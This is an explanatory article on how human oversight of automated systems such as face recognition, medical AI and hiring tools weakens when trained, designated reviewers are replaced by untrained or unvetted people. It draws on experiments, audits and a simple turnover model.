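# Human oversight of automated systems when designated overseers are replaced by untrained or unvetted people

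## What a designated overseer does and how someone else comes to do it

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person checks what the system produces and can stop or change it. Police forces, welfare agencies, hospitals and AI companies all rely on it, and they are often allowed to use a system only because they promise that a qualified person will check it. The designated overseer is the person or class of people that an organisation formally assigns to this job. A substitute is anyone who does the job in the designated overseer's place, with or without a formal appointment.

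A single investigator's request can be enough to pass part of an overseer's work to someone else. The Facial Identification Section of the New York Police Department (NYPD) ran about 26,000 face recognition analyses in 2025, and department policy calls for a peer review and a supervisor's approval before a candidate match goes to an investigator. According to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*, an investigator in a case involving a pro-Palestinian demonstrator bypassed that process by enlisting an official of the city's Fire Department, who ran the search in Clearview AI, a commercial face-search service. A judge later found that the search "clearly contravene[d] official NYPD policy". The official did part of the work of the NYPD's review chain without belonging to it, and it is unclear whether the official was good at comparing faces.

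### The job

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight broadly, as the supervision of a system by at least one natural person, who usually has the authority to influence what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as deliberate supervision by people whom an organisation has designated, trained and given a place in its structure. Someone like the Fire Department official counts as an overseer under the broad definition but not the stricter one, because nobody had assigned the role. The stricter definition makes sense for deciding who answers for a bad outcome, but the broad one is more useful for studying which errors get through, because that depends on whoever actually looked at the output.

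An overseer repeats a cycle of tasks, which Gaube and colleagues break into monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. Their example is software that marks possible bleeding on head scans. A radiologist compares the software's marks with the image, judges whether a mistake would endanger the patient, and overrides the output if so. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for a slow decline in the software's accuracy. A substitute can end up in any of these roles, or in the role of a rater, a person whom an AI company or its contractor pays to compare, score or correct AI outputs.

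*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) notes that employers usually fill the role with experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures. In the paper's workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every test and found that ineffective and frustrating. Participants then asked for, among other things, a clear account of their task and responsibilities. The workshops did not measure how many errors participants missed, but they suggest that even a well-qualified newcomer has something to learn about overseeing.

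### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues hold that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they set out four conditions that a person must meet to achieve this.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option". Even when the controls work, an organisation can stop overseers from using them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *TechDispatch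 #2/2025* (2025).

An overseer has epistemic access when they know enough about the situation in which they have to decide. They need to know what the system is doing, how it can fail, which interventions exist and what each would lead to, but this knowledge need not be perfect.

Self-control is the overseer's ability to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep or intoxication removes this ability, and a monotonous job can too. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone monitoring a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander.

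An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to do the job properly. An overseer with full power, full knowledge and perfect self-control could still hold racist views and use an admissions system's override to disadvantage applicants of colour. Milder conflicts can also compromise intentions, as when a hiring manager who wants the strongest shortlist is also responsible for its fairness. Employers can undermine intentions too. In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued welfare debt notices from automated income matching, staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but management's performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions.

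The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues can summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They don't list competence separately because a competent person knows what to do and can do it, which the other conditions already cover. Their argument is conceptual, and they acknowledge that how much a given factor, such as a course or a deadline, contributes to each condition is partly an empirical question.

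The scheme is useful for thinking about replacement because its conditions apply to a person, while job descriptions and organisation charts describe a role. Causal power mostly comes with the role, since the stop button works for whoever is in the position to press it. Knowledge, self-control and intentions do not, so somebody has to establish them again for each new overseer.

### Untrained and unvetted

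Being untrained is different from being unvetted, though people confuse the two. An untrained reviewer lacks the instruction or demonstrated skill that the role requires. An unvetted reviewer may have that skill, but nobody has checked their identity, conflicts of interest, reliability or clearance.

An overseer who hasn't been trained mainly lacks epistemic access. Training that shows people a system's errors can help them recognise such errors later, and a reviewer who missed it has to learn from live cases, if at all. Sterz and colleagues think that training can also support the other three conditions: it can teach manoeuvres for taking control, help people notice when their attention is slipping, and make clear what the job requires. A lack of training may therefore weaken those conditions too.

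Without a background check, the organisation loses its grounds for believing that a reviewer has suitable intentions and, to a lesser degree, self-control, since a reliability check may reveal a drinking problem. The missing check does not change the reviewer, who may still be honest, sober and without a stake in the outcome.

Untrained reviewers and corrupt ones make different patterns of errors. An untrained reviewer misses wrong outputs wherever they are hard to spot. A reviewer with a grudge or a financial interest misses them selectively and may do very well on everything else. A skills test would catch only the untrained reviewer, and a background check only the corrupt one. Legislators have paid more attention to skill. The EU AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, to choose competent and trained overseers, but Sterz and colleagues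 find little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions. Checking identity matters for both problems, because if nobody has verified who the reviewer is, the training certificate on file may belong to someone else.

Designated overseers can themselves be poorly trained. In Britain, police use retrospective face recognition to compare an image from a camera or a website with custody photographs. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a possible match through further enquiries. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, nearly two-thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Only 13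 percent of eligible users answered, so the true share could be quite different. The harm a substitute does should therefore be judged by comparison with the person actually replaced, who may not have been well trained, rather than with the overseer described in the job description.

### Three routes of replacement

Turnover is the share of reviewers who leave in a year and are replaced. Replacing them can weaken oversight without anyone deciding to weaken it. A reviewer resigns, a personnel office fills the post, and the file records a new name and start date. The file may contain little about how the new reviewer was prepared. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found that London's Metropolitan Police does not officially record completion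 rates for its training on live face recognition and does not refresh that training. A line manager or a long-serving colleague is best placed to notice a drop in quality, but each arrival looks ordinary on its own, and if turnover is high, the colleagues who remember the old standard leave too.

With local appointment, a branch, unit or client office chooses the reviewers, but a different body sets the requirements. Records can correctly show that the office appointed someone without showing whether it applied the central standard, a looser one of its own, or none. If the role was never defined, no one can tell whether the wrong person holds it. Greater Manchester Police had neither a policy for using the national database nor defined roles for using face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

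The central body could notice if it asks and the local offices reply. British police forces have to audit 1 percent of their face recognition records, but the auditor, like the overseer, is appointed locally. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports National Police Chiefs' Council figures showing that seven forces had appointed no auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none.

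An informal stand-in is a substitute whom nobody appointed. The people on the spot arrange it themselves, as when a colleague covers a shift under someone else's login or an investigator asks a friend in another agency for a favour. The records then show the designated overseer's name or no name. Only the people who made the arrangement know about it, and they have little reason to mention it, so discovery tends to come from outside. In New York, it took a court case to expose the Fire Department search, and a Legal Aid Society complaint about the use of outside agencies led to the later watchdog investigation.

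That investigation also found gaps that could let a stand-in go unnoticed. Biometric Update reports that about a third of the searches the NYPD's Intelligence Division recorded in 2024 and 2025 were marked as having received no supervisory review, though the department's written requirement was ambiguous. Police units authorized to run searches had also failed to document peer reviews. These gaps don't prove that unqualified people did the reviewing, but the records could look the same whether the right person, the wrong person or nobody reviewed a search.

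### Detection, false alarms and automation bias

Comparing a substitute with a designated overseer requires counting two kinds of mistake separately. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that a reviewer rejects. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 90 correct and 10 wrong, and four reviewers each review all of them.

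| Reviewer | Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | Correct outputs rejected (of 90) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% | 89 |
| Leans on the system | 2 | 1 | 20% | 1% | 91 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90 |
| Suspicious of everything | 9 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 54 |

The careful reviewer scores slightly worse in the last column than the one who never looks. A single accuracy score can mislead in this way when most outputs are correct. The detection rate can also mislead on its own, because the suspicious reviewer scores highest on it.

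Signal detection theory, a body of methods from psychology, deals with this by separating how well a reviewer can tell good from bad and how readily the reviewer rejects. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human overseers and call the two quantities sensitivity and response bias. If z is the function that turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, then

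- sensitivity: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to reject. The suspicious reviewer catches more errors than the careful one but has a d′ of only 1.3, compared with about 2.1. The reviewer who relies on the system has a d′ of 1.4 and a c of 1.6, while the careful reviewer's c is 0.2. Training should mostly help with a low d′. A high c may instead come from fear of the boss, which training will not remove.

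Langer and colleagues extend the method from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, but someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A substitute who applies a different standard will flag different outputs as errors.

The same arithmetic applies to machine overseers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit recommendations, some with planted mistakes. Together the models caught over 99 percent of the mistakes, but one of them rejected between 58 and 96 percent of the correct recommendations, depending on how detailed an account of the work accompanied each recommendation.

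Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it, accounts for the second row of the table. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is especially likely with a system that performs well, because it is then rational to spend one's attention elsewhere, and because people become careless after a long run without bad consequences. Experienced overseers are therefore susceptible too, since they have had more time than newcomers to become careless.

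### Why a replacement is hard to see

The careful reviewer in the table sends back 17 of 100 outputs. Each return takes time and may annoy someone, such as an applicant who has to wait or a detective who wanted a name. A reviewer who approves everything finishes sooner, causes fewer disputes and signs the same form. Managers normally see figures for output, backlog and complaints, and on those figures the replacement looks like an improvement. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward this rapid acceptance. Requiring reviewers to file a report whenever they override the system may have the same effect, if reviewers fear that they cannot justify the override.

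Agreement with the system is no better as a guide. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. EDPS uses this figure to ask whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. It is right not to conclude that they weren't, because a flawless reviewer would also agree with the program 95 percent of the time if the program were right that often.

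Rereading a small sample of finished cases often fails to show that a reviewer is missing errors. Suppose a reviewer approves 1,000 outputs without reading them, and one in a hundred is wrong. An auditor who rereads 1 percent of them sees ten, and the chance that all ten are correct is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. The errors the auditor misses come to light only when a claimant appeals or a suspect produces an alibi. Calculating a reviewer's detection rate requires knowing how many outputs were wrong, and in ordinary work nobody knows that number. Airport security addresses this with seeded errors, which are known wrong items placed among the real ones. Software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images and records whether the screener on duty reacts.

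## What experiments show about trained and untrained reviewers

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong and can give the same outputs to experts and untrained people. The most detailed comparisons involve faces, because passport offices and police forces rely on staff to check the results of face recognition software.

### Finding one face among eight

When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches the photographs of existing holders and lists the faces most similar to the applicant's. An officer then looks for the applicant on that list, since a match under another name suggests identity fraud. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on this task. Commercial software picked eight lookalikes for each applicant from a database of more than a million passport photographs. In half of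 the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked lookalike with an older photograph of the applicant, typically taken six to ten years earlier. Participants reviewed 180 of these lists and had 18 seconds for each to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there.

Seven of the participants were facial examiners, specialists who spend much of their day on detailed comparisons in cases of suspected fraud. Another 24 were ordinary passport officers, who had limited training and checked candidate lists daily among other duties. The remaining 48 were students and members of the public with no training. The examiners were right on 69.1 percent of the lists, the passport officers on 48.1 percent and the untrained people on 47.6 percent.

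People who did this job for a living and people who had never done it scored within half a percentage point of each other. Both groups scored below 50 percent, the score anyone would get by answering "not there" every time. They did better than the 11 percent expected from choosing at random among the nine possible answers, but the software's lookalikes often fooled them. Benchmark tests of the software leave out these human errors, so White and colleagues suggest halving the benchmark scores to estimate how well software and staff perform together under conditions like those in their experiment.

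The examiners did better mainly because they made fewer wrong picks. When the applicant was absent, they correctly rejected the list about 25 percentage points more often than the other groups. When the applicant was present, they chose the right face about 18 points more often and a wrong face about 20 points less often, but they wrongly rejected the list as often as the other groups did. If a list without the applicant counts as a wrong output, the examiners had a higher detection rate at about the same false-alarm rate, so they were better at telling faces apart, not just more reluctant to choose. This would greatly benefit a police force, since a wrong pick can send detectives to an innocent person. A passport office that only wanted to know which lists deserve a closer look would mainly get fewer false alerts, because the examiners flagged no more of the true matches.

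Years of service did not predict accuracy. The passport officers had served from two months to 26 years, and the correlation between length of service and score was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Among the examiners, the correlation was zero. Individual staff members, including examiners, scored from 20 to 85 percent. Replacing one passport officer with another could therefore change the error rate far more than replacing an average officer with an average student.

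These results fit an earlier experiment at the Sydney passport office. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) gave officers ten seconds to decide whether a photograph on a laptop showed the student standing at their desk. The officers wrongly accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent photographs and rejected 6 percent of the valid ones. The task was easier than real fraud detection, because the valid photographs were only days old and each false one came from a pool of just 17 students of the same sex. In a follow-up test with pairs of photographs, officers took much longer than students over each decision but were no more accurate overall. Nearly all the officers had completed a training module on comparing faces part by part.

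The 2015 experiment has several limits. It tested only seven examiners, and their advantage may not come from training. The passport office had no formal selection test at the time, but people who were good at comparing faces may have sought out the specialist job or stayed in it. Face recognition software is also much better now, so a current system would put different faces on the list. Half of the lists contained the applicant, whereas by one estimate only about 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent. People tend to overlook things that seldom occur, and White and colleagues suspect that accuracy at work is substantially worse than in their test. They suggest checking this by inserting known matches into the daily workload.

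### What a short course adds

The examiners' training might explain why they did better, if their years of practice don't. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed eleven courses for police, passport, border and intelligence staff, mostly from government agencies in Australia, Finland, Britain and the United States. Most lasted a day or less. All of them covered facial anatomy, taught trainees to compare faces feature by feature, and included exercises with feedback. Fewer than half mentioned that identifying unfamiliar faces is difficult, and only one cited research to support any of its material.

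The researchers then measured accuracy before and after four of the courses. The participants were 236 practitioners and 152 novices. Of the novices, 92 served as control groups and received training in something else, such as workplace safety.

Two of the courses were online and took an hour. Sixty students who completed them improved no more than the control group on any of three tests. A small or noisy experiment can miss an improvement, so Towler and colleagues also calculated that the results were between 33 and 111 times more likely if the courses had no effect than if they had one.

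The half-day course was a fairer trial because an experienced instructor taught it in person to 204 employees of an Australian government agency. They had worked in face comparison for an average of seven years. Their accuracy did not improve either, including among the 99 who had never had such training. Yet 93 percent believed the course had made them more accurate, compared with 31 percent of a control group that took an online course in conflict resolution.

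Only the longest course, three days of feature-by-feature comparison for a British police service, had any measurable benefit. Its 32 trainees became more accurate on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, in which people decide whether two good photographs show the same person. They did not improve on a test with images like those in their casework, such as a custody photograph beside a blurred frame from a security camera. After the course, they were right 72 percent of the time on that test, compared with 71 percent for the untrained control group.

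A certificate from one of the short courses is almost no evidence that its holder compares faces better than someone without one. Yet many organisations treat attending such a course as evidence of competence, and the four courses qualified people to make real identifications. The training may even do harm if it strengthens people's misplaced confidence in their own judgment, as Towler and colleagues fear. If a supervisor asks a newly trained replacement whether the training helped, the replacement will probably say it did.

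The finding concerns perceptual skill, and a short course may still be worthwhile for other reasons. An hour's instruction could plausibly teach a rule to the British investigators who did not understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. Towler and colleagues did not test whether trainees learned such rules.

### Choosing people for natural ability

People vary widely in how well they recognise faces, and the differences are stable over time and partly inherited. Psychologists call the best performers super-recognisers. In *Solving the Border Control Problem*, Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016) gave the Glasgow test to seven super-recognisers and two groups of 20 ordinary people, one of which could earn extra money for accurate answers. The super-recognisers were right 97 percent of the time, the paid group 88 percent and the unpaid group 87 percent. The chance to earn money made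 people more willing to answer "same person" (a shift in response bias), but their ability to tell faces apart (their sensitivity) stayed about the same.

Selection can also work inside an existing workforce. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, Dunn, Towler and colleagues (2023) screened 1,600 employees of the New South Wales Police Force with three standard face tests. Fifteen people scored at least 1.7 standard deviations above the normal average on every test, and 54 met a looser rule that required only the average of their three scores to be that high. Many weeks later, those who agreed to further testing took the candidate-list test that White and colleagues had devised for passport staff. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) gave the same test to seven super-recognisers.

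| Group | People tested | Correct answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% | White and colleagues |
| Passport officers with limited training | 24 | 48.1% | White and colleagues |
| Police super-recognisers, looser rule | 38 | 65.4% | Dunn and colleagues |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | White and colleagues |
| Police super-recognisers, strict rule (also counted under the looser rule) | 11 | 73.4% | Dunn and colleagues |
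| Super-recognisers | 7 | 76% | Towler and colleagues |

None of the differences between examiners and super-recognisers on this test is statistically significant, but with so few examiners, a real difference could easily go undetected. The gap between these two groups and everyone else is much clearer. An informal stand-in with no training could therefore be as accurate as a specialist, but this is unlikely, because only about 1 in 100 of the police employees met the strict standard.

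Super-recognisers and examiners also make different kinds of mistakes. Towler and colleagues gave 20 difficult face comparisons from an international proficiency test to 16 forensic examiners, 37 super-recognisers and 106 novices, 65 of whom were London police officers with no professional experience of face comparison. They measured accuracy as the chance that a person rates two photographs of the same face as more alike than two photographs of different faces, so guessing would score 50 percent. Examiners scored 91 percent, super-recognisers 88 percent and novices 76 percent. In a large share of their errors, super-recognisers declared with high confidence that two different people were the same person, which examiners never did. Examiners called nearly 10 percent of the comparisons inconclusive, while super-recognisers almost never did.

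*Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found a similar contrast. Its 13 super-recognisers, none of whom had forensic training, mostly chose the ends of a seven-point scale, whereas the 57 examiners used all of it. Pairs of examiners also agreed more than pairs of super-recognisers, averaging 0.48 against 0.26 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. This caution and consistency may well come from training, although the study could not separate training from experience. They matter because a detective will probably act differently on a confident identification than on a doubtful one. A gifted substitute could therefore be as accurate as the designated overseer and still give investigators more confident mistakes.

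Forensic examiners' advantage over untrained people also depends on how much time they have. In a test where participants saw each pair of faces for only two seconds, examiners did no better than students. They did better only when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers did well even with two seconds. On the proficiency test, examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on average and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. An organisation that hires an examiner and then sets a quota of several faces a minute may get little benefit from the examiner's expertise.

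### Radiologists and a mistaken AI

The passport software offered eight faces without recommending any of them. Many other systems suggest a single answer, which makes it easier for a reviewer to go along with the machine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each image a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and were shown a category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was right for all of the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

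| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal when the AI was wrong, though even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of those images. When the AI was right, the most experienced radiologists were less than three percentage points more accurate than the least experienced. If the AI were wrong on only 1 percent of images and the rates in the table stayed the same, the inexperienced radiologists would be right 79.1 percent of the time and the very experienced ones 81.9 percent. Few managers would notice that difference, even though the very experienced radiologists would catch more than twice as many of the AI's mistakes.

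The exact percentages may not carry over to real hospitals. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* credits the experiment with a strong design but notes that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. The simulated AI was also wrong on 12 of 40 images, which would make it a poor product. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare these results with how the radiologists performed without AI.

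A smaller experiment on brain scans did make that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature. Without the AI, inexperienced readers correctly rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings, moderately experienced readers in 18 and very experienced readers in 19. With the false marks, the inexperienced readers did so in only 7 readings and the moderately experienced in 14, while the very experienced stayed at 19.

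The study had only nine readers, so its exact numbers are uncertain. The three groups looked equally good on these scans without AI, and differed only when the AI gave them bad advice. A test of ordinary professional skill could therefore pass a substitute who is much worse at overseeing an AI than the person they replace.

Both experiments included suggestions that made an image look worse than it was. An AI can also fail to flag a cancer, and then the reviewer has nothing on the screen to disagree with. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a later study in which such misses reduced the median share of cancers readers found from 71 to 39 percent. The readers also spent less time looking at those cancers, which suggests that the AI affected where they searched as well as what they concluded.

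Experience helps radiologists but does nothing for passport officers, perhaps because it involves different things in the two jobs. A very experienced radiologist has usually had years of specialist education and supervision as well as practice, and some of the weaker doctors may have left the field. A passport officer with 20 years of service may have had one short course and little chance to learn which past decisions were wrong. Towler and colleagues give a similar explanation for the gap between passport officers and facial examiners, who receive mentoring and feedback from senior colleagues. None of these studies assigned people at random to different careers, so it is unclear how much each factor contributes.

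EDPS uses the mammography experiment to argue for showing readers how confident the AI is and teaching them its strengths and weaknesses. Both ideas are reasonable, but Dratsch and colleagues tested neither. Given the results for face comparison courses, a hospital would benefit from measuring whether such teaching changes how many errors its staff catch.

### Qualified people with preferences

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a European Commission Joint Research Centre experiment that tested whether professionals correct a biased system or add biases of their own. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 other people act as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in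 for working ability, and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

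Professionals who received the warning followed the generic AI no less than others followed the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans, and professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender bias disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink.

Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. The advice still influenced the professionals' choices, as did their own preferences. For example, those who said beforehand that they preferred men were more likely to choose men, and this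 effect was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

In the experiment, hiring people from the right profession did not prevent discrimination. The results also suggest that replacing one qualified person with another can change who benefits, since German professionals said they preferred German applicants and Italian professionals said they preferred Italians. If a bank moved its loan reviews from Milan to Frankfurt, the new reviewers could have the same qualifications as the old ones and still favour different customers. The experiment had no group of laypeople, so it cannot show whether an untrained substitute would discriminate more than a professional.

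In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer's point of view and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Some decisions that seem to reflect a reviewer's personal values may therefore reflect the employer's instructions, and a replacement given the same instructions would probably behave similarly.

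### Checking the output of language models

Reviewers increasingly check text from large language models (LLMs), where an error can be a false sentence in a fluent paragraph. A good way to test substitute reviewers would be to plant errors in texts and give the same texts to experts and novices. Published trials of this kind are hard to find, but some recent work measures how experts perform or describes what they notice.

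*EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which three LLM agents rate videos of teaching. The researchers deliberately made some of the ratings wrong, and experts stated how far they agreed with each one. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors (51 percent of the false positives and 40 percent of the false negatives) and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. Treating the pooled results as those of a single reviewer gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, barely half that of the careful reviewer in the previous section's worked example.

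Even when experts disagreed with the AI, they rarely revised their own ratings. That is harmless if their first rating was right, but it means an organisation needs to record objections separately from final scores. If it keeps only the scores, it may have no record that someone spotted an error.

Reviewers who know the subject seem to catch some errors that others miss. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions about scientific literature, describes an answer that put a sequence of tests in the wrong order. A scientist noticed the error, but a developer of the model had missed it. One example cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that skill with the technology is a poor substitute for knowledge of the subject, at least when the error is a matter of scientific fact.

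In the same work, scientists spotted incorrect and incomplete answers on their own, but a structured list of error types appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, especially subtle fabrications and faulty citations. Such a list is easy to give to a replacement, but it is unknown whether it would bring a novice close to an expert's detection rate. That seems unlikely for errors like the misplaced sequence, which a reader would need to know the subject to recognise.

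### Which differences between people matter

For face comparison, a score on a realistic test predicts performance much better than a certificate or a long career does. An organisation that has to replace a reviewer can therefore test candidates before appointing one. White and colleagues recommend tests that imitate the actual workflow, and the aneurysm results indicate that these tests should also include wrong suggestions from the machine. However, a high score on one task is a poor predictor of performance on some related ones. Dunn and colleagues found that their super-recognisers were no better than ordinary people at remembering the scene in which they had first seen a face.

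Feedback is the most promising way to make practice useful, but Bobak and colleagues describe the gains from it in earlier studies as minor. In an experiment by Dowsett and Burton, cited by Towler and colleagues, people who were poor at comparing faces did better in later tests after working alongside someone who was good at it. The courses that failed to improve accuracy all gave feedback during their exercises, so a few hours of it is evidently too little. If it takes months of mentoring to turn a newcomer into an examiner, a replacement who arrives after the last examiner has left will have no one in the office to provide it.

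Working in teams may also reduce how much depends on a single person. In the international proficiency test, forensic laboratories that submitted a joint answer from two to seven people scored 97.4 percent, higher than individual examiners or super-recognisers. Towler and colleagues do not know how each laboratory reached its answers or what tools it used. Still, losing one member of a team does not remove all the skill, as losing a sole reviewer does.

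Reviewers' values need a different check, one that covers many decisions. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, no single choice between two applicants proved that anyone was discriminating. The researchers saw the bias only when they added up thousands of choices and compared them with the applicants' gender and nationality. An employer who suspects that a new reviewer decides differently from the old one would have to do much the same, for instance by giving both reviewers the same set of cases.

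## Turnover and the replacement of experienced staff

Reviewers usually leave one at a time, and each replacement needs time to learn the job. The number of extra errors that get through depends on how often reviewers leave, how long replacements take to learn, and how much better experienced reviewers are than new ones.

### How turnover leads to missed errors

Let q be the yearly turnover and T the number of years a newcomer needs to become competent. A team of N reviewers that fills every vacancy at once takes in qN newcomers a year. If only competent reviewers leave, each newcomer spends the full T years learning, so at any moment qN × T people are still learning. Dividing by N gives the share of reviewers who are not yet competent:

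s = qT

In most offices some newcomers also leave. If everyone is equally likely to leave, however long they have served, the chance that a reviewer stays for at least T years is exp(−qT). The share of the team with less service than that is

s = 1 − exp(−qT)

This share is a little lower because some newcomers leave before they finish learning, so the average newcomer spends less than T years as a learner.

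Take an invented team of ten reviewers. Four leave each year (q = 0.4) and a newcomer needs six months to become competent (T = 0.5). The simple formula gives s = 20 percent and the exponential one gives 18 percent, so about two of the ten are learners at any time. Now suppose that the system produces 500 wrong outputs a year, that competent reviewers catch 70 percent of them and that learners catch 50 percent. If everyone handles an equal share of the work, the team misses

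500 × [0.3(1 − s) + 0.5s] = 150 + 100s

| Situation | Share still learning (s = qT) | Wrong outputs missed in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves | 0% | 150 |
| 40% turnover, six months to learn | 20% | 170 |
| 40% turnover, a year to learn because the mentors have left | 40% | 190 |
| Everyone replaced at once | 100% | 250 |

In this example, losing the mentors does as much damage as the ordinary turnover did. The new team misses errors at a rate of 250 a year only until it has learned the job. If that takes six months, the team misses 125 errors in that time, compared with 75 for the old team. It may well take longer, since nobody is left to teach them.

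Turnover does no harm in this model if experienced reviewers are no better than new ones. The Australian passport officers whom White and colleagues tested scored about the same as untrained people, so an office could replace many of them without much effect on accuracy. Losing the facial examiners would reduce accuracy far more.

The model also leaves out who leaves and when. *When Does Employee Turnover Matter?* notes that research has found no consistent link between a group's overall turnover and its performance. It suggests looking at how good the leavers were, how close together they left, which positions they held, and how good the remaining members and the newcomers are. If two teams each lose a fifth of their reviewers in a year, the one that loses its two best people in the same week is probably much worse off.

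### What a written procedure cannot hand over

An organisation can try to shorten the learning period with written instructions. These work well for the parts of the job that stay the same, such as which documents to request and whom to notify, but less well for what a reviewer has learned about a particular system. Someone who has checked payroll matches for a year may know that the software tends to confuse fathers and sons who share a name, or to mistake a yearly bonus for a monthly wage. A manual could include these patterns, but the reviewer may never have put them into words, and the list goes out of date when the supplier changes the software.

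The lessons of past overrides are also easy to lose. A case file normally contains the final decision, but it may not record why a reviewer rejected the system's suggestion or whether the rejection turned out to be right. A new reviewer who gets a similar case then has to work out again whether to reject the suggestion.

A reviewer's standing is even harder to pass on to a replacement. A manual can authorize any reviewer to stop the system, but someone on probation takes a greater personal risk in doing so than a reviewer who has been right several times before. A newcomer may therefore spot an error and still let it through.

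Experienced reviewers can lose skill while still in the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people stay competent to oversee an AI system by practising the underlying work, which the system now does. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may gradually lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. The article recommends that reviewers regularly work without the system, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. It is an opinion piece and does not measure how quickly reviewers lose skill. If it is right, though, length of service is a poor guide to competence, and a lawyer from a firm that still drafts by hand might be a better overseer than the one they replace. Newcomers who have never drafted contracts would take longer to learn, because the system now does the work that used to train them.

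### What studies of turnover have measured

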